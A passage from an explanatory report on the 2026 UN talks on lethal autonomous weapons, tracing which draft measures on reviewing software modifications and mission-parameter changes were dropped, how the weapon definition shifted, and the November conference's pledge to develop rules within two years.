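By the time the experts adopted a final text by consensus on 4 September 2026, several of these measures had been weakened or dropped. In its August working paper, the ICRC objected that the July draft no longer restricted use to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC traced that restriction to the December perimeter clause, although the clause uses only the looser phrase "military objects".

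On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", while "should" risked weakening existing duties. The chair also replaced wording such as "substantially" with "material" to reduce ambiguity. Neither word defines how much a recognition model may change before somebody has to review it.

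Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that in the last two days of the talks, Russia, the United States and others had the text cut further, so that it no longer mentions design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. France told the preparatory meeting that the adopted text also lacks legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters. The United States confirmed that the group had run out of time to agree on when and how to review modifications.

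| December 2025 measure | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Not among the losses that France or Human Rights Watch listed |
| No significant self-made change to mission parameters | Missing, according to France |
| Deactivation or self-destruct mechanism | Not among the listed losses |
| Restriction to "military objects" | By-nature limit gone by July, according to the ICRC |
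| Review of significant modifications | Missing, according to France |

A limit's absence from those two lists is weak evidence that it survived. Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, and that guidance might have included the limits on scale. The measure most relevant to frequent updates clearly did not survive.

The definition also changed between June and September. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the June text kept the December draft's reference to "functionally integrated" components. The September version covers weapons and components "operating together" that are "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operating the system. The chair said the new wording means the same, but the article questions this because a loose network of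 sensors and analysis software could now count as part of the weapon. An update to a distant sensor could then change an autonomous weapon even if the drone and its kernel stayed the same.

The word "capable" also affects drones that wait for approval. The chair recorded that the test is what a system can do, not what its designers intended. A drone that could attack on its own but waits because of a software setting would probably fall within the definition, while one whose safety board physically prevents an attack without an operator's signal might not.

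### Two more years

The expert group's text went to a review conference of the convention's 128 member states in November 2026. By September, 76 states, 70 of them members, had called for negotiations on binding rules. Those 70 are a majority of the members, but the convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision.

The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a pledge to develop rules within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, says around 100 countries support legally binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding. Some formal meetings had been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

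News reports describe the outcome of the UN talks differently. *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that states agreed to start drafting an international instrument, whereas *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) emphasises that the talks ended without a mandate for a treaty. Both can be right, since an instrument may be a political declaration rather than a treaty.

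Some observers and former military officials want states to consider negotiating outside the convention. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions came about that way, and the United States and Russia joined neither. Drafting inside the convention will run into 2028. A drone that receives new software every three weeks will go through about 35 versions in the two years until then.
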